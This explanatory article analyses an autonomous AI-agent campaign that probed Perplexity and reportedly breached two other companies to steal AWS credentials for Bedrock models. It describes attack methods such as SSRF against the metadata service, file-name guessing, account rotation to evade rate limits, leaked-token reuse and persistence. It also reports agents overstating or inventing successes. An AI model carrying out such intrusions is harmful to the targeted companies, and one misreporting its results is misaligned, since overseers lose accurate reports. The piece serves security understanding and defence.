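# The autonomous AI agent attack on Perplexity and two other companies, October to December 2026

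## What happened, and what does a reader need to know first?

From 24 October to 8 November 2026, an unidentified person or group used AI agents to try to break into Perplexity, an American company best known for its AI search service. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools and reacting to the results. These agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program made for security testing. They were looking for cloud credentials, which are keys or tokens that let their holder use a company's rented computing services. The attacker wanted credentials that would give access to two advanced AI models on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's customers pay to use such models. Perplexity says that every attempt on its systems failed. While investigating, its staff found that the attacker's own server was publicly accessible and held files with evidence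 of intrusions at two other companies. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026), a digest of an early press report, says that the agents took Amazon credentials from both companies but never got access to the two models.

The attack took place in October and November. Most of the coverage dates from the first days of December only because Perplexity waited until then to publish, so "the December attack on Perplexity" is a misnomer. Faisal (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials*, gives the whole sequence:

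- **24 October 2026:** The first activity at Perplexity. Over the next few days the attacker opens accounts with throwaway email addresses and probes the company's systems at a low volume.
- **2 November:** The agents switch to scanning at high speed. Perplexity Computer, the company's own AI agent product, which it also uses to watch its logs, flags the activity.
- **4 November:** Perplexity warns the two other companies, while the attacks are still going on.
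- **8 November:** By this date the probing has stopped.
- **2 December:** Perplexity publishes its report, and the first press accounts appear.

Nine days passed between the first activity and the alarm. The delay is more understandable given that the early probing was slight and a few new accounts are common on a public website. Faisal dates the quiet phase to 24–28 October and reports nothing for the next four days. The other two companies received a warning within two days of the alarm, and public disclosure came four weeks after the warning.

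### Perplexity, AWS and Amazon Bedrock

Perplexity's main product answers questions by finding relevant web pages and having a language model write an answer from them. In June 2024, when news publishers were accusing the company of plagiarism, its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, defended it in an interview carried by Fortune (2024), partly by saying that Perplexity was simply aggregating what other companies' AI systems generate. That remark was more than two years old when the attack began, but a company that builds on other firms' models needs credentials for them, which makes it a plausible target for someone seeking such credentials. This is only an inference from how the business works, and the operator may have had other reasons for choosing Perplexity.

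Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business. Companies rent storage, processing power and ready-made software services from AWS instead of buying their own machines, and they pay for what they use. Perplexity keeps at least some of its files there. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes AWS audit logs that recorded the agents' failed guesses at file names.

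Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that offers frontier models (the most capable ones on the market) from several developers through a single API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A customer's program sends text and receives the model's reply, and AWS bills the customer for the use. The customer doesn't need hardware or a separate contract with each developer's platform, but the program does need a credential.

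A person logging in to a website may have to type a password and then confirm the login on a phone. Programs run at all hours with nobody there to confirm anything, so they usually prove which account they act for with a key, a long string of characters. Unless the account's owner has added further restrictions, AWS checks only that the key is valid and that the owner has given it permission for the request. A stranger who gets a copy of the key can therefore use it from anywhere with an internet connection, and AWS bills the owner for that use.

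In 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked one of their own AWS test keys on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and turned on logging so that they could read whatever a thief asked for (Krebs on Security, 2024). Somebody picked up the key within minutes and used it to power a sex-chat service, without needing to break into anything or know whose key it was. Over two days, the researchers counted more than 75,000 successful requests to AI models on Permiso's account.

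Each key opens only what its owner has allowed it to open, and the owner can cancel it. A key to a company's file storage may not work for calling an AI model. So the agents could take AWS credentials at two companies, as reported, and still not get the models. Faisal writes that neither intrusion produced credentials that would have given access to the models through Bedrock.

### How fetching a web page can expose a credential

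Keys often leak because a programmer has left one in code or a settings file. They can also leak through servers that fetch web links supplied by users, which a service like Perplexity has to guard against in particular because its servers do this. If such a server fetched any address it was given, a user could have it fetch one inside the company's own network that the user could not reach directly. In a rented cloud, the server may be able to reach a metadata service, which supplies credentials to programs running on that machine.

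Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means getting a company's server to make a request that the attacker could not make directly. The server works as designed, but nobody has configured it to refuse requests to addresses it should not contact. The agents tried SSRF at Perplexity, among other methods, but the company's checks on outgoing requests stopped it.

### AI agents and agent frameworks

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that carries out the instructions in that text. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a faulty program. The model writes an instruction to run the program, and the software runs it and sends the error message back to the model. The model uses the message to write its next instruction. This repeats until the program works, the model stops giving instructions, or someone stops the agent.

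Automated programs that try thousands of addresses or passwords from a list have been around for decades, and they stop at the end of the list. An AI agent can read the reply to a failed attempt and try something that nobody listed in advance. It can do this badly and spend hours on an idea that a skilled person would have dropped in a minute, but running it for those hours costs little.

A long job often needs more than one AI agent. An agent framework is software that gives one or more agents tasks, tools and shared memory, so that several can work at once and use each other's findings. Le Monde Informatique's *Un agent autonome a tenté de pirater Perplexity pour dérober des identifiants* (2026) describes how one such framework, Cairn, breaks an initial goal into a series of tasks and then redirects the work according to the results. These frameworks usually come without a model, so whoever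 runs one has to connect a model and normally has to pay to use it.

The word "autonomous" appears in nearly every headline about the case, but it can only mean that nobody had to choose each step of the attack. The agents still got their goal from an operator, the unidentified person or group who ran the servers behind the attack. Faisal goes too far in writing that the attacker "was not a person at a keyboard" and was instead Cairn, and the same article mentions the goal that an operator had set. Le Monde Informatique more carefully says that the operation could continue without constant human intervention.

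### Penetration testing and criminal intrusion

Cairn is a tool for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The owner hires testers or uses its own staff. Both sides agree beforehand which machines the testers may attack and how far they may go, and the testers then report the weaknesses they found so that the owner can fix them. Large companies commission such tests routinely, and anyone can download many of the tools for free.

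A criminal intrusion can look exactly like an authorized security test. The intruder may run the same program, send the same requests, and find the same forgotten key. The two differ in whether the owner consented and what happens to the findings afterwards, but the traffic doesn't show whether the owner consented. This is why a tool with a legitimate purpose could be used in an attack on three companies, and why its publication as open-source software is hard to judge as simply good or bad.

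Before Perplexity encountered Cairn, ThreatRoundup had covered a server takeover that involved Cairn and a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix when someone first exploits it.

### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything the public knows about this attack comes from one document, Perplexity's report of 2 December, and the facts given here come from journalists' accounts of it. Many outlets covered the report, in several languages. For example, English, French and Russian accounts all give a peak of about 48,000 requests in thirteen minutes. Their agreement does very little to confirm the figure, because they all drew on the same report.

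Perplexity's report rests on two kinds of evidence. For events on its own systems, the company has logs of what the agents requested and what the servers returned. These logs are good evidence, but Perplexity is vouching for its own security, and it sells the product it credits with raising the alarm. Le Monde Informatique writes that the platform's protections "auraient empêché" (are said to have prevented) any compromise, using the conditional mood that French newspapers use for claims they have not confirmed themselves.

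The evidence about the two other companies, which Faisal calls Company A and Company B, comes from material on the attacker's server, including the agents' own notes on their work. Perplexity could read those notes but could not check them against the two companies' systems. The headline on Markovic's article nevertheless presents the compromise of both firms as fact. On the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026), in *Взломщик, который не устаёт и не сдаётся. Perplexity столкнулась с автономной кибератакой*, writes only of a possible compromise and adds that Perplexity's specialists could not independently confirm its extent. Antipov's account is closer to Perplexity's own, because the company warned that the agents' records could overstate the breaches.

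People at Company A and Company B are best placed to settle the matter, but ThreatRoundup reported on 3 December that neither company had commented publicly. Perplexity has not said who the operator was.

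## What did the agent try at Perplexity?

The press has published enough figures from Perplexity's logs to reconstruct most of the campaign. The agents tried to find unlisted parts of the company's API, make its servers fetch internal addresses, guess the names of stored files, gain higher privileges and access other customers' data. Most of the traffic came in three bursts totalling 43 minutes on 2 and 3 November.

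### From 24 October to 8 November

The campaign began with what Markovic calls "a handful of disposable accounts". Whoever controlled them used them for reconnaissance, which means examining a system to learn its features and how its servers respond. The volume of activity was low, but none of the articles gives a figure or names the features involved.

Faisal's account of the quiet phase ends on 28 October. The operator seems to have stayed active after that, because Punto Informatico's *Perplexity rileva e blocca furto di token con tool AI* reports new accounts appearing from 24 October until 6 November. Antipov counted more than 40 of them by 4 November. If only a handful existed in late October, the operator or the agents must have opened most of the rest within a few days of the big sweep. The final total may be somewhat higher, since Antipov's count stops two days before the last new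 account appeared.

On 2 November the agents started scanning Perplexity's API at high speed. In the largest burst, they sent about 48,000 requests to some 28,000 possible addresses in 13 minutes. Perplexity Computer raised the alarm the same day. Two more bursts followed on 3 November, each lasting 15 minutes, with about 9,300 and 12,700 requests. The press reports don't explain the drop, but the agents may have had fewer addresses left to try, or Perplexity may already have been blocking accounts.

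The agents also spent 14 hours guessing the names of stored files. AWS's audit logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups in that time. None of the articles dates this activity, so it's unclear whether it came before or after the bursts.

By 4 November the traffic had come through about 290 proxy addresses. A proxy relays traffic so that the receiving website receives the proxy's address instead of the sender's. Le Monde Informatique writes that some of the addresses were residential and others belonged to cloud services. One person with suitable software can use all 40 accounts and 290 addresses, so these figures don't show how many attackers or agents were involved.

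No traffic figures cover the days after 3 November, except perhaps those for the undated file lookups. The probing had stopped by 8 November, and the reason is not public. The operator may have given up on Perplexity, run out of money or accounts, or decided that the other two companies were better targets.

Reports differ slightly on how long the activity lasted. From 24 October to 8 November is 15 days, or 16 if both end dates count. Markovic and Faisal write "two weeks", and ThreatRoundup has "about two weeks". Le Monde Informatique gives the same start and end dates but writes "près de deux semaines" (nearly two weeks), which is a little too short. That figure may run only to the last new account on 6 November, 13 days after the start, or it may be loose rounding. Faisal's phrase "by November 8" also means the last request could have come a day or so earlier.

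More importantly, the agents may have been idle for much of the "two weeks", which is the fifteen days from the first known activity to the end of the probing. The published record has a few days of light probing, a gap with little in it except perhaps new accounts, two days with heavy bursts, and then several days with no figures. This doesn't show a continuous attack, although "two weeks" suggests one and Faisal even writes that the agent "kept attacking for two weeks".

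### What each kind of attempt was for

A web service's API has many addresses, each of which performs an operation, such as starting a search or returning a user's settings. Developers usually publish some of these addresses for customers. Others exist only for the company's own apps or staff, and a few may be left over from old versions. Guessing at 28,000 addresses is a way to find the unpublished ones. An address found this way may still reject requests from anyone without permission, but it would have given the agents another place to look for a mistake.

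The agents also tried SSRF, a more direct route to what the operator wanted. They submitted links to features that fetch outside content, and ThreatRoundup names Perplexity's internal systems and the AWS metadata service as the targets. If the metadata service had responded, the agents could have obtained a working AWS credential without first finding a leaked key, though that credential might not have had permission to use the models on Bedrock.

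ThreatRoundup adds that some of the probes "called back" to an outside server belonging to the attacker. These features are designed to fetch pages from outside servers, and such a request exposes nothing internal by itself, so the callbacks weren't necessarily a partial success. A request to an address inside Perplexity's network would have been dangerous, but the company says its checks blocked every attempt to make one.

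The agents guessed file names in Amazon S3, the AWS service for storing files. Someone who can't list the stored files can still request one by name and see whether the request succeeds, and the settings files where keys get left behind often have conventional names. The agents tried more than 3,300 different names, looking for files that held secrets or settings. According to Markovic, they did not open any private files.

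The two remaining kinds of attempt concerned what an existing account is allowed to do. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that an account is not supposed to have, such as administrator permissions on an ordinary user's account. Administrators can often see settings and connections to other services that users cannot, so their permissions are useful to someone looking for credentials. The articles do not identify the permissions the agents sought at Perplexity.

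The agents also tested whether one customer's account could reach another customer's data. Online services commonly keep many customers' data on shared systems and rely on software checks to keep it separate. The operator wanted access to two AI models, and it is less obvious how this test would have helped. One plausible explanation is that customers store their own keys, and some of those keys might have worked on Bedrock. It's also possible that the agents were running through a standard list of security tests, which usually includes this one whatever the tester is looking for.

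Faisal counts six techniques, the sixth being "constant evasion". Evasion, however, was only a means of keeping the other five going.

### How fast was the traffic?

The agents reportedly sent 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of about 62 a second. Nearly every article reports a speed of more than 200 requests a second, and several wrongly treat it as the speed of the whole burst. Le Monde Informatique and Markovic, for example, both convert 48,000 requests in 13 minutes to more than 200 a second.

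The figures are consistent if 200 requests a second was a short peak. Punto Informatico calls it a peak ("un picco"), and Antipov writes only that the scan reached this speed. The agents could have kept it up for at most four of the 13 minutes, because 48,000 requests at 200 a second take 240 seconds.

The averages for all the traffic with published counts are:

| Activity | Requests | Duration | Average rate |
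|---|---|---|---|
| Largest burst, 2 November | about 48,000 | 13 minutes | about 62 a second |
| Smaller burst, 3 November | about 9,300 | 15 minutes | about 10 a second |
| Larger burst, 3 November | about 12,700 | 15 minutes | about 14 a second |
| File lookups, date unknown | 3,681 | 14 hours | about one every 14 seconds |

The two bursts on 3 November were smaller and much slower than the previous day's burst. The first ran at about a sixth of that burst's average speed, and the second at a little under a quarter.

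The three bursts add up to about 70,000 requests. This is probably most of the campaign's traffic, because Perplexity, in a statement that Faisal quotes, describes "tens of thousands of probing attempts" in total. The number of requests overstates how many different ways the agents tried to get in. The largest burst had about 1.7 requests for every candidate address, so either the agents tried many addresses more than once, or part of the burst was not address guessing. Markovic writes that the high-speed sweeps included SSRF attempts, which could account for some of the extra requests.

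The agents looked up files much more slowly, at about 263 an hour, while the largest burst was over 800 times faster. Fewer than 400 of the lookups can have been repeats, since more than 3,300 of the names were different. But correctly guessing the name of one readable file with a key in it could have been more useful to the operator than the whole burst, so the headline figure of 48,000 is a poor measure of how dangerous the attack was.

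### Does the speed show that AI was involved?

The request rate alone does not show that a language model was involved. Ordinary scanning programs without one can send hundreds of requests a second from a single computer, so they could easily produce a burst that averages 62 requests a second and briefly passes 200.

The speed of the burst suggests that an agent probably started a conventional scanner, or wrote a short program to do the same job, and looked at the results afterwards, rather than choosing the requests one at a time. A language model usually needs at least a second or so to write an instruction, and it then has to read the result before it can react. Even several agents could not sensibly do this 62 times a second. Markovic reports that each of Cairn's agents worked in an environment with Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing that comes with many ready-made tools.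 If an agent did use a scanner or program, the speed would depend on that software and the network connections, and a human tester using the same tools could have matched it.

The file lookups are harder to interpret. There was one every 14 seconds, which is slow enough for a model to have read each reply before choosing the next name, but a simple script working slowly through a list would produce the same rate. The order of the names might show which it was. If later guesses built on what earlier ones had found, something was adapting to the replies. Perplexity would have the data to check this, but the press accounts give only the totals.

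An AI agent can save an attacker much more time on the work between scans than on the scans themselves. This work includes deciding what to look at, making sense of thousands of replies and choosing what to try next. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a notice from a security centre at the University of Texas, gives an example from a different campaign. It quotes Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which says it watched an agent do "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". Counting requests per second would not measure this saved labour.

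The often-repeated figure of 276 follow-up tasks comes from one of the other campaigns, and there is no comparable figure for Perplexity. Antipov writes that the agent changed tactics after failures and carried on. That would be better evidence of AI than any traffic rate, but the article gives no example of a particular failure at Perplexity and what the agent did next. The main public evidence that AI agents carried out this attack is the material on the attacker's server, where Perplexity found Cairn and the agents' records.

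It is unclear what the operator did and what the agents did in the opening days. Markovic says "the attacker" created the first accounts and the agent later switched to high-speed scanning. Faisal says the agent did both.

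## Why did the attempts at Perplexity fail?

"Outbound URL validation and authorization checks blocked every probe," Perplexity wrote in its report, which Markovic quotes. Outbound URL validation checks the links that the company's servers are about to fetch, and authorization checks decide what each account may do. Both are ordinary safeguards that don't depend on AI. Perplexity Computer, the company's AI agent product, spotted the attack in the logs and alerted the security team. Some of the coverage mistakenly credits Computer with stopping the attack.

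### How the checks work

Perplexity can't refuse every link that users supply, so it has to work out where each one leads and refuse those that lead inside its own network. This is difficult because a link usually contains a name, and the server must look up the network address behind that name before it can connect. A harmless-looking link can therefore lead to an internal address, and the agents disguised their links in several ways.

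Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, attributes the failure of these attempts to the timing of the check. In a post quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), Srinivas writes that the validator "resolves and checks the IP at connection time". This means the software tests the actual address just before the server connects to it, so it makes no difference how the link was written.

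Markovic reports that Perplexity's systems denied the attempts to gain higher privileges and to reach other customers' data. Authorization checks block such attempts by comparing each request with the permissions of the account that sent it. The server refuses an ordinary account's request for an administrator's function. When a customer asks for a stored record, the server also has to confirm that the record belongs to that customer.

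### Why didn't tens of thousands of attempts wear them down?

If each attempt had a small, independent chance of success, this many attempts would make a break-in almost inevitable. For example, if the chance were one in 10,000, then 70,000 attempts, roughly the total of the three big bursts, would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^70,000, or about 99.9%. Guessing weak passwords works somewhat like this.

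Luck plays no part in a correct authorization check. An ordinary account that requests an administrator's function gets the same refusal the first time and the 70,000th time, because neither the rule nor the account's permissions have changed. A different request can work, but only if it reaches a place where a programmer forgot the check or got it wrong. Sending many requests therefore helps an attacker only if they are varied enough to find such a mistake. AI agents may be good at looking for these mistakes, because they can try many features without getting bored.

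The link-fetching attempts could have succeeded only if at least one feature skipped the address check or applied it badly, the AWS metadata service answered with a credential, and that credential had permission to call the two models on Amazon Bedrock. AWS offers a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires an extra exchange that a server merely fetching a link normally can't complete. The press accounts don't mention whether Perplexity uses it.

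Other mistakes could have caused harm in fewer steps. A missing ownership check on a single API operation might have exposed another customer's data. A settings file that outsiders could read might have given the agents a key directly.

The phrase "blocked every probe" probably overstates how much Perplexity's controls did. The agents guessed at about 28,000 API addresses, and many of these presumably didn't exist. A request to a nonexistent address fails regardless of a company's security. The same applies to the thousands of failed file lookups. Depending on its settings, AWS may return the same refusal for a private file as for a nonexistent one, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the file existed. Only the attempts that reached a working feature and requested something forbidden tested Perplexity's controls, and the press accounts don't include a count of these.

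Faisal counts rate limits as a third defence that held. They cap how many requests an account or address can send in a given time. The limits may have slowed the agents, but they didn't keep them out. According to The Hacker News, the agents moved to a newly created account whenever they hit the limit on the old one. Even if about 40 accounts had shared the largest burst equally, each would have sent some 1,200 requests in 13 minutes, so either the limits were fairly high or they didn't cover all of this traffic. It mattered more that a new account had no more permissions than the last one.

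### What did Perplexity Computer do?

Besides watching the logs, Computer sorts Perplexity's incoming security alerts, according to Europa Press' *Un agente de vigilancia de Perplexity bloquea el ataque de una IA* (2026). On 2 November it warned the security team of activity that, in Europa Press' translation of Perplexity's words, clearly went beyond routine crawling of the internet. Many recently created accounts were exploring the company's APIs and submitting suspicious links to features that fetch outside content.

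Part of the difficulty was recognizing that the accounts belonged together. The Hacker News reports that no single account showed the full extent of the probing. Any one of them might have looked like a curious user or a badly written script. But the accounts had things in common, including temporary email addresses and the outside servers their links led back to. Antipov credits Computer with connecting dozens of accounts in this way. Europa Press mentions the analysis that connected them but doesn't say whether Computer or the staff did it.

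It's hard to tell how much Computer added. A simple alarm that counts requests could have caught the largest burst. The slow reconnaissance in October would have been a better test, but there is no report that Computer flagged it at the time. Connecting the accounts was probably more useful than noticing the burst, since it let Perplexity treat them as one campaign and follow the campaign as new accounts appeared. The press accounts lack the details needed to compare Computer with ordinary monitoring software: how soon after the burst began it raised the alarm, how many false alarms it raises in a normal week, and what other tools had already detected.

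Computer may also have helped with the repairs. According to a summary on the news aggregator Digg, it drafted changes to harden Perplexity's systems, which engineers then reviewed and released. The evidence for this is weaker than for Computer's role in raising the alarm, which several press reports describe. If the summary is right, the human review was sensible. A faulty change to a live system can lock out real users or open a new security hole, and attackers can mislead an agent that reads logs by sending text that ends up in them.

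### Did one AI agent block another?

Europa Press is almost certainly wrong that Computer, Perplexity's surveillance agent, blocked or rejected the six techniques used against the company. An agent that watches logs normally learns of a request only after a server has handled it, but the server has to refuse a dangerous request before carrying it out. Europa Press itself describes Computer as a system that sorts alerts and monitors logs, which fits detecting attacks much better than blocking them.

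Perplexity also distinguishes between raising the alarm and blocking the attack. In the passages that Markovic quotes, Computer "flagged the probing" and "escalated it to the security team", while the link validation and authorization checks blocked the requests. Antipov divides the credit in the same way. The timing fits this account too, because the agents sent two more large bursts on 3 November, the day after Computer raised the alarm, and new accounts kept appearing until at least 6 November. Perplexity didn't need the alarm to stop the attack as long as the checks kept blocking the requests.

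TecStudio's *Perplexity detecta agente de IA que tentou roubar chaves do Bedrock* (2026) makes a milder claim, that Computer pieced together the scattered probes and helped block access to internal tools and user data. This could be true in a limited sense. Staff can close accounts once they know which ones belong to a campaign, and Faisal mentions that blocks on network addresses forced the agents to switch to others. But none of the sources explains how Computer helped with the blocking, and TecStudio was relaying another site's article about Perplexity's report.

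If Perplexity had switched Computer off in October, the same checks would probably have blocked the same requests. But the company might have taken longer to find the attacker's server, which its staff tracked down during the attack, and to warn the two other companies. Detection may therefore have mattered more to those companies than to Perplexity.

### Can Perplexity's account be trusted?

According to Europa Press, Perplexity argues that security teams can match the speed of an AI-driven campaign by combining solid basic controls with an AI-assisted response. Perplexity sells an AI agent, so it has a commercial interest in promoting AI-assisted response. But its report credits ordinary checks, rather than its product, with blocking the attempts, which makes its explanation of why they failed fairly believable. The praise for Computer's detection deserves more doubt because it comes without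 any comparison.

The claim that nothing was taken matters more, and Perplexity has a stronger interest in it. The company states that none of the attempts to reach "internal services, other users' data, or credentials succeeded". It has decent evidence for this. Its application logs recorded what the linked accounts requested and how the servers responded. The failed file lookups were also recorded in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, which is useful because AWS rather than Perplexity produces that record.

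The attacker's server may hold further evidence. The Hacker News lists "receiver logs" and material extracted by the agents among the files there. The logs would record traffic that reached the attacker from outside. If one of Perplexity's servers had leaked a credential, it might have appeared in these files. Press accounts of the files deal mostly with the other two companies, though, so this is a possible check on Perplexity's claim more than a reported result.

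All of this evidence has gaps. A successful attempt can look like an ordinary request, which makes it harder to count than a failed one. Perplexity could count only the activity it had connected to the campaign, so its total would leave out any account it never connected. AWS doesn't log requests for individual files unless the customer has turned that on. Perplexity had evidently done so for at least some of its storage, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether it had done so for all of it. The end of the probing by 8 November doesn't show whether the attempts failed, because an attacker might stop after finding nothing or after finding enough.

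An outside investigator with access to the logs could close some of these gaps by looking for related accounts that Perplexity missed, testing whether every link-fetching feature applies the address check, and confirming which storage the audit logs covered. AWS could help determine whether anyone used a stolen Perplexity key to call models on Bedrock. Those calls would have been billed to Perplexity's AWS account, so the billing records should include them even if the theft itself left no trace.

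The coverage includes no independent review of the evidence. Faisal, Antipov, Europa Press and TecStudio quote nobody outside Perplexity on whether its defences held. This is common when a company discloses its own incident, and it isn't a sign that anything is wrong, but a second account can add a lot. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an AI-driven intrusion. As the victim, it could describe the operator only as some kind of autonomous agent framework. Five days later the party responsible published its own version. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two disclosures as showing the same event "from opposite ends".

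Perplexity and outside researchers have disagreed about the company's security before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports a case from March involving Computer itself. A researcher named Astarabadi extracted a token that gave access to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and found that the token worked on a personal laptop outside the product's protected environment. Perplexity revoked the token as soon as it saw Astarabadi's post. Astarabadi had thought the use was free, but Perplexity replied that its records showed 197 billing events charged to the user. Astarabadi accepted this but still objected that a thief could use such a token from anywhere until it expired.

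Another dispute ended with less agreement. The security company SquareX reported that a hidden interface in Comet, Perplexity's web browser, could run commands on users' computers. Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Neither dispute is direct evidence of whether the attack in October and November failed. But in the March case, the researcher had found a weakness that the company acted on, and the company had billing records that the researcher lacked. An outside review of the autumn attack could similarly combine outside researchers' findings with the company's internal records.

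## What happened at the two other companies, and how good is the evidence?

The agents made no progress at Perplexity, but they apparently had more success at two other companies during the same period. Files on the attacker's server describe break-ins at Company A, through a token left in old code, and at Company B, through a demonstration system. The agents recorded taking AWS credentials from both. Much of this is probably true, but neither company has publicly confirmed it, and part of the evidence is the agents' own descriptions of what they did.

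### The exposed server

Some of the links that the agents submitted to Perplexity led back to a machine the attacker controlled. Perplexity examined it and found 207 open ports, the numbered points where a computer's programs accept connections. An ordinary website needs only one or two. According to ThreatRoundup, most of the open ports belonged to small throwaway web servers. Twenty-nine of these servers listed their files to any visitor without asking for a password, more than 10,000 files in all.

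Punto Informatico writes instead that many of the requests to Perplexity came from this server. The links are more likely to have led to the server, because the agents' traffic passed through about 290 proxies and tracing it would have led to those first. Faisal writes that the 10,000 files were spread across all 207 ports, but Antipov, Markovic and ThreatRoundup all report that 29 had open listings.

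The agent in the Perplexity case may have left so many ports open by repeatedly starting small web servers without shutting them down. One command is enough to start such a server, which can be used to move a file between machines or find out whether a target has opened a link. This is a guess, although Unit 42 discovered a different attacking agent's infrastructure because that agent had started a file server in its own home directory.

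The 10,000 files included scripts, activity logs and workspaces (folders where the agents kept their work on each target), so their number doesn't measure how much the agents stole. Antipov reports that two of the campaigns were still running when Perplexity found them, and that the goal of all three was access to two models on Amazon Bedrock. Since the campaigns also shared a server, one operator very likely ran all of them. Perplexity described itself as "one of at least three targets", which is sensibly cautious because the operator may have had other servers or deleted older work.

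The open listings also put the victims at risk. If the agents saved working credentials there, anyone who found the server could have copied them, which would have made it more urgent to cancel them.

### Company A: a token in old code

The agents started by looking for leaked keys in public code and its history, published software packages, container images (bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run) and apps. Faisal adds that they then tested any credentials they found.

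Markovic quotes Perplexity as writing that at Company A the agent "found a live customer OAuth credential in deleted git history". OAuth is a standard that lets one program act for a user in another by presenting a token instead of the user's password. Git records successive versions of code, so a token that a programmer publishes by mistake and then deletes stays in the earlier versions. The reliable fix is to cancel the token, which evidently nobody had done.

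Markovic reports that the agent used the token to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. According to ThreatRoundup, the exposed credentials also gave the agent access to internal systems and AWS credentials. ThreatRoundup doesn't say how the agent got from the workspace to the internal systems, or whether the AWS credentials belonged to Company A or its customer.

The keys the agent took may have belonged to the customer or to Company A. Customers often store keys in an online service so that it can connect to their other accounts. If the agent took keys of this sort, Company A's defences may have worked as designed, and the customer would be the main victim. If the keys were Company A's, the agent got past the separation between one customer's workspace and the company's own systems, and other customers may have been at risk too. The mention of internal systems suggests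 that the keys were Company A's, but ThreatRoundup's summary is too short to be sure. In either case the customer lost control of a workspace, so the usual count of two victims is probably too low.

The reported way in is quite believable, because leaked credentials often keep working for years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that in August 2026, AWS still accepted 88% of 10,616 keys that had leaked publicly over the previous four years. The median working key was five years old, and its owner had never replaced it.

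The 88% is higher than it would be for all leaked keys, because the sample includes only keys that worked when Truffle Security first found them. Truffle Security sells scanning software and timed the study's publication to coincide with a product launch. The credential at Company A was an OAuth token, which another service issues under its own rules. The study therefore makes the story plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

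### Company B: a demonstration system

The reported intrusion at Company B began in a demo environment, a copy of a product set up to show how it works. ThreatRoundup writes that the agent took password stores, AWS keys and Kubernetes secrets. Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines, and its "secrets" are the passwords and keys those programs use.

This sounds worse than the breach at Company A, but it may have been less serious. If the demo contained only invented customers and ran in a separate cloud account, a thief could take everything in it and get very little. Even genuine AWS keys might have controlled nothing outside the demo. But some companies connect their demos to real systems because that is easier, or use the same passwords in both, and ThreatRoundup doesn't say which kind of demo this was.

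The agent also reportedly set up persistence, meaning a way to get back in later. New passwords alone might not keep an intruder out, so Company B would have to find whatever the agent had left behind or rebuild the system.

### AWS credentials, but not the models

Neither intrusion reportedly gave the operator access to the two models. Punto Informatico reports that attempts to reach them were blocked, which could mean that the agents tried the stolen keys on Bedrock and AWS refused because the keys lacked permission. Punto Informatico also describes the models as Perplexity's own. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the agents sought access to the same two models at companies with no stated connection to Perplexity.

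Such a refusal wouldn't be surprising. In Truffle Security's sample, only 768 of the working keys, about one in twelve, belonged to companies and gave full control of an AWS account.

The thefts could have done harm even without Bedrock, because an AWS key may let a thief read stored files, copy databases or start machines at the owner's expense, depending on the key's permissions. Neither Faisal nor ThreatRoundup mentions any such use.

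The investigation that reported the break-ins also reported that the agents never reached the models, and this second claim is easier to believe. Access to the models was the whole aim, so an agent that had obtained it would almost certainly have recorded it. When agents misreport their own results in a summary, the usual worry is that they overstate their success, so a recorded failure is fairly credible.

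The evidence is weak on what the agents did after Perplexity last looked at the workspaces. The workspaces were still in use when Perplexity found them, so the files can't show any later activity, and the accounts don't give the date of Perplexity's last look. The two companies could check their own AWS bills for later activity.

### The warnings of 4 November

In the two days between the alarm and the warnings, Perplexity's staff had to follow the links to the server and read enough of the files to recognize two other victims. The speed mattered because the attacks were still going on. A company that cancels its stolen keys on the day it hears of them may escape with little damage. It isn't public whether these two did so, or when the agents first got in. Faisal's phrase "had already breached" means only that the intrusions happened before Perplexity found the server.

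The Hacker News reported on 3 December that the names of the two companies had not been disclosed, and neither had commented publicly by then. We can infer very little from their silence. A breached company may want to finish its investigation first, or to deal only with the customers and regulators it has to inform. A company that found no breach would have no reason to come forward, since a denial would reveal that it was one of the two.

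### How far can the agents' notes be trusted?

Perplexity's warning that the agents' records could overstate the breaches makes sense given how the Cairn framework keeps them. Cairn assigns further work based on stored "facts", its term for what its agents have learned, but each one is only something an agent wrote down.

Suppose an agent opens a page headed "Administrator" and notes that it has administrator access, although the page would have rejected every command. A second agent reads the note and plans its work on the assumption that it is correct. A third writes in its summary of the campaign that the company has lost control of the system. The error now appears in three places and looks well established, even though none of the agents invented anything.

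Credentials are especially easy to misjudge. A string can have the right format for an AWS key but be useless because it has expired or its owner has cancelled it. Programmers put sample keys in documentation, and a demo system may well contain made-up passwords. Some security teams also plant decoy keys that only raise an alarm when somebody tries to use them. An agent that found any of these could easily have recorded it as a successful theft.

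Something similar happened in an attack that Anthropic described in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against roughly thirty organizations. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. Claude reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Newer models may do this less often, but these errors concerned the kind of claim that matters most at Company A and Company B. A few of the intrusions in that campaign were real, though, so a tendency to exaggerate doesn't mean that nothing happened at the two companies.

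The agents in the Cairn campaigns did record failures. Markovic reports that Perplexity counted 37 conclusions in which the agent had marked a line of attack as a "dead end". This makes the notes somewhat more credible, because an agent that called everything a success would be much less believable. Later tasks used 19 of the 37 as starting points for something new.

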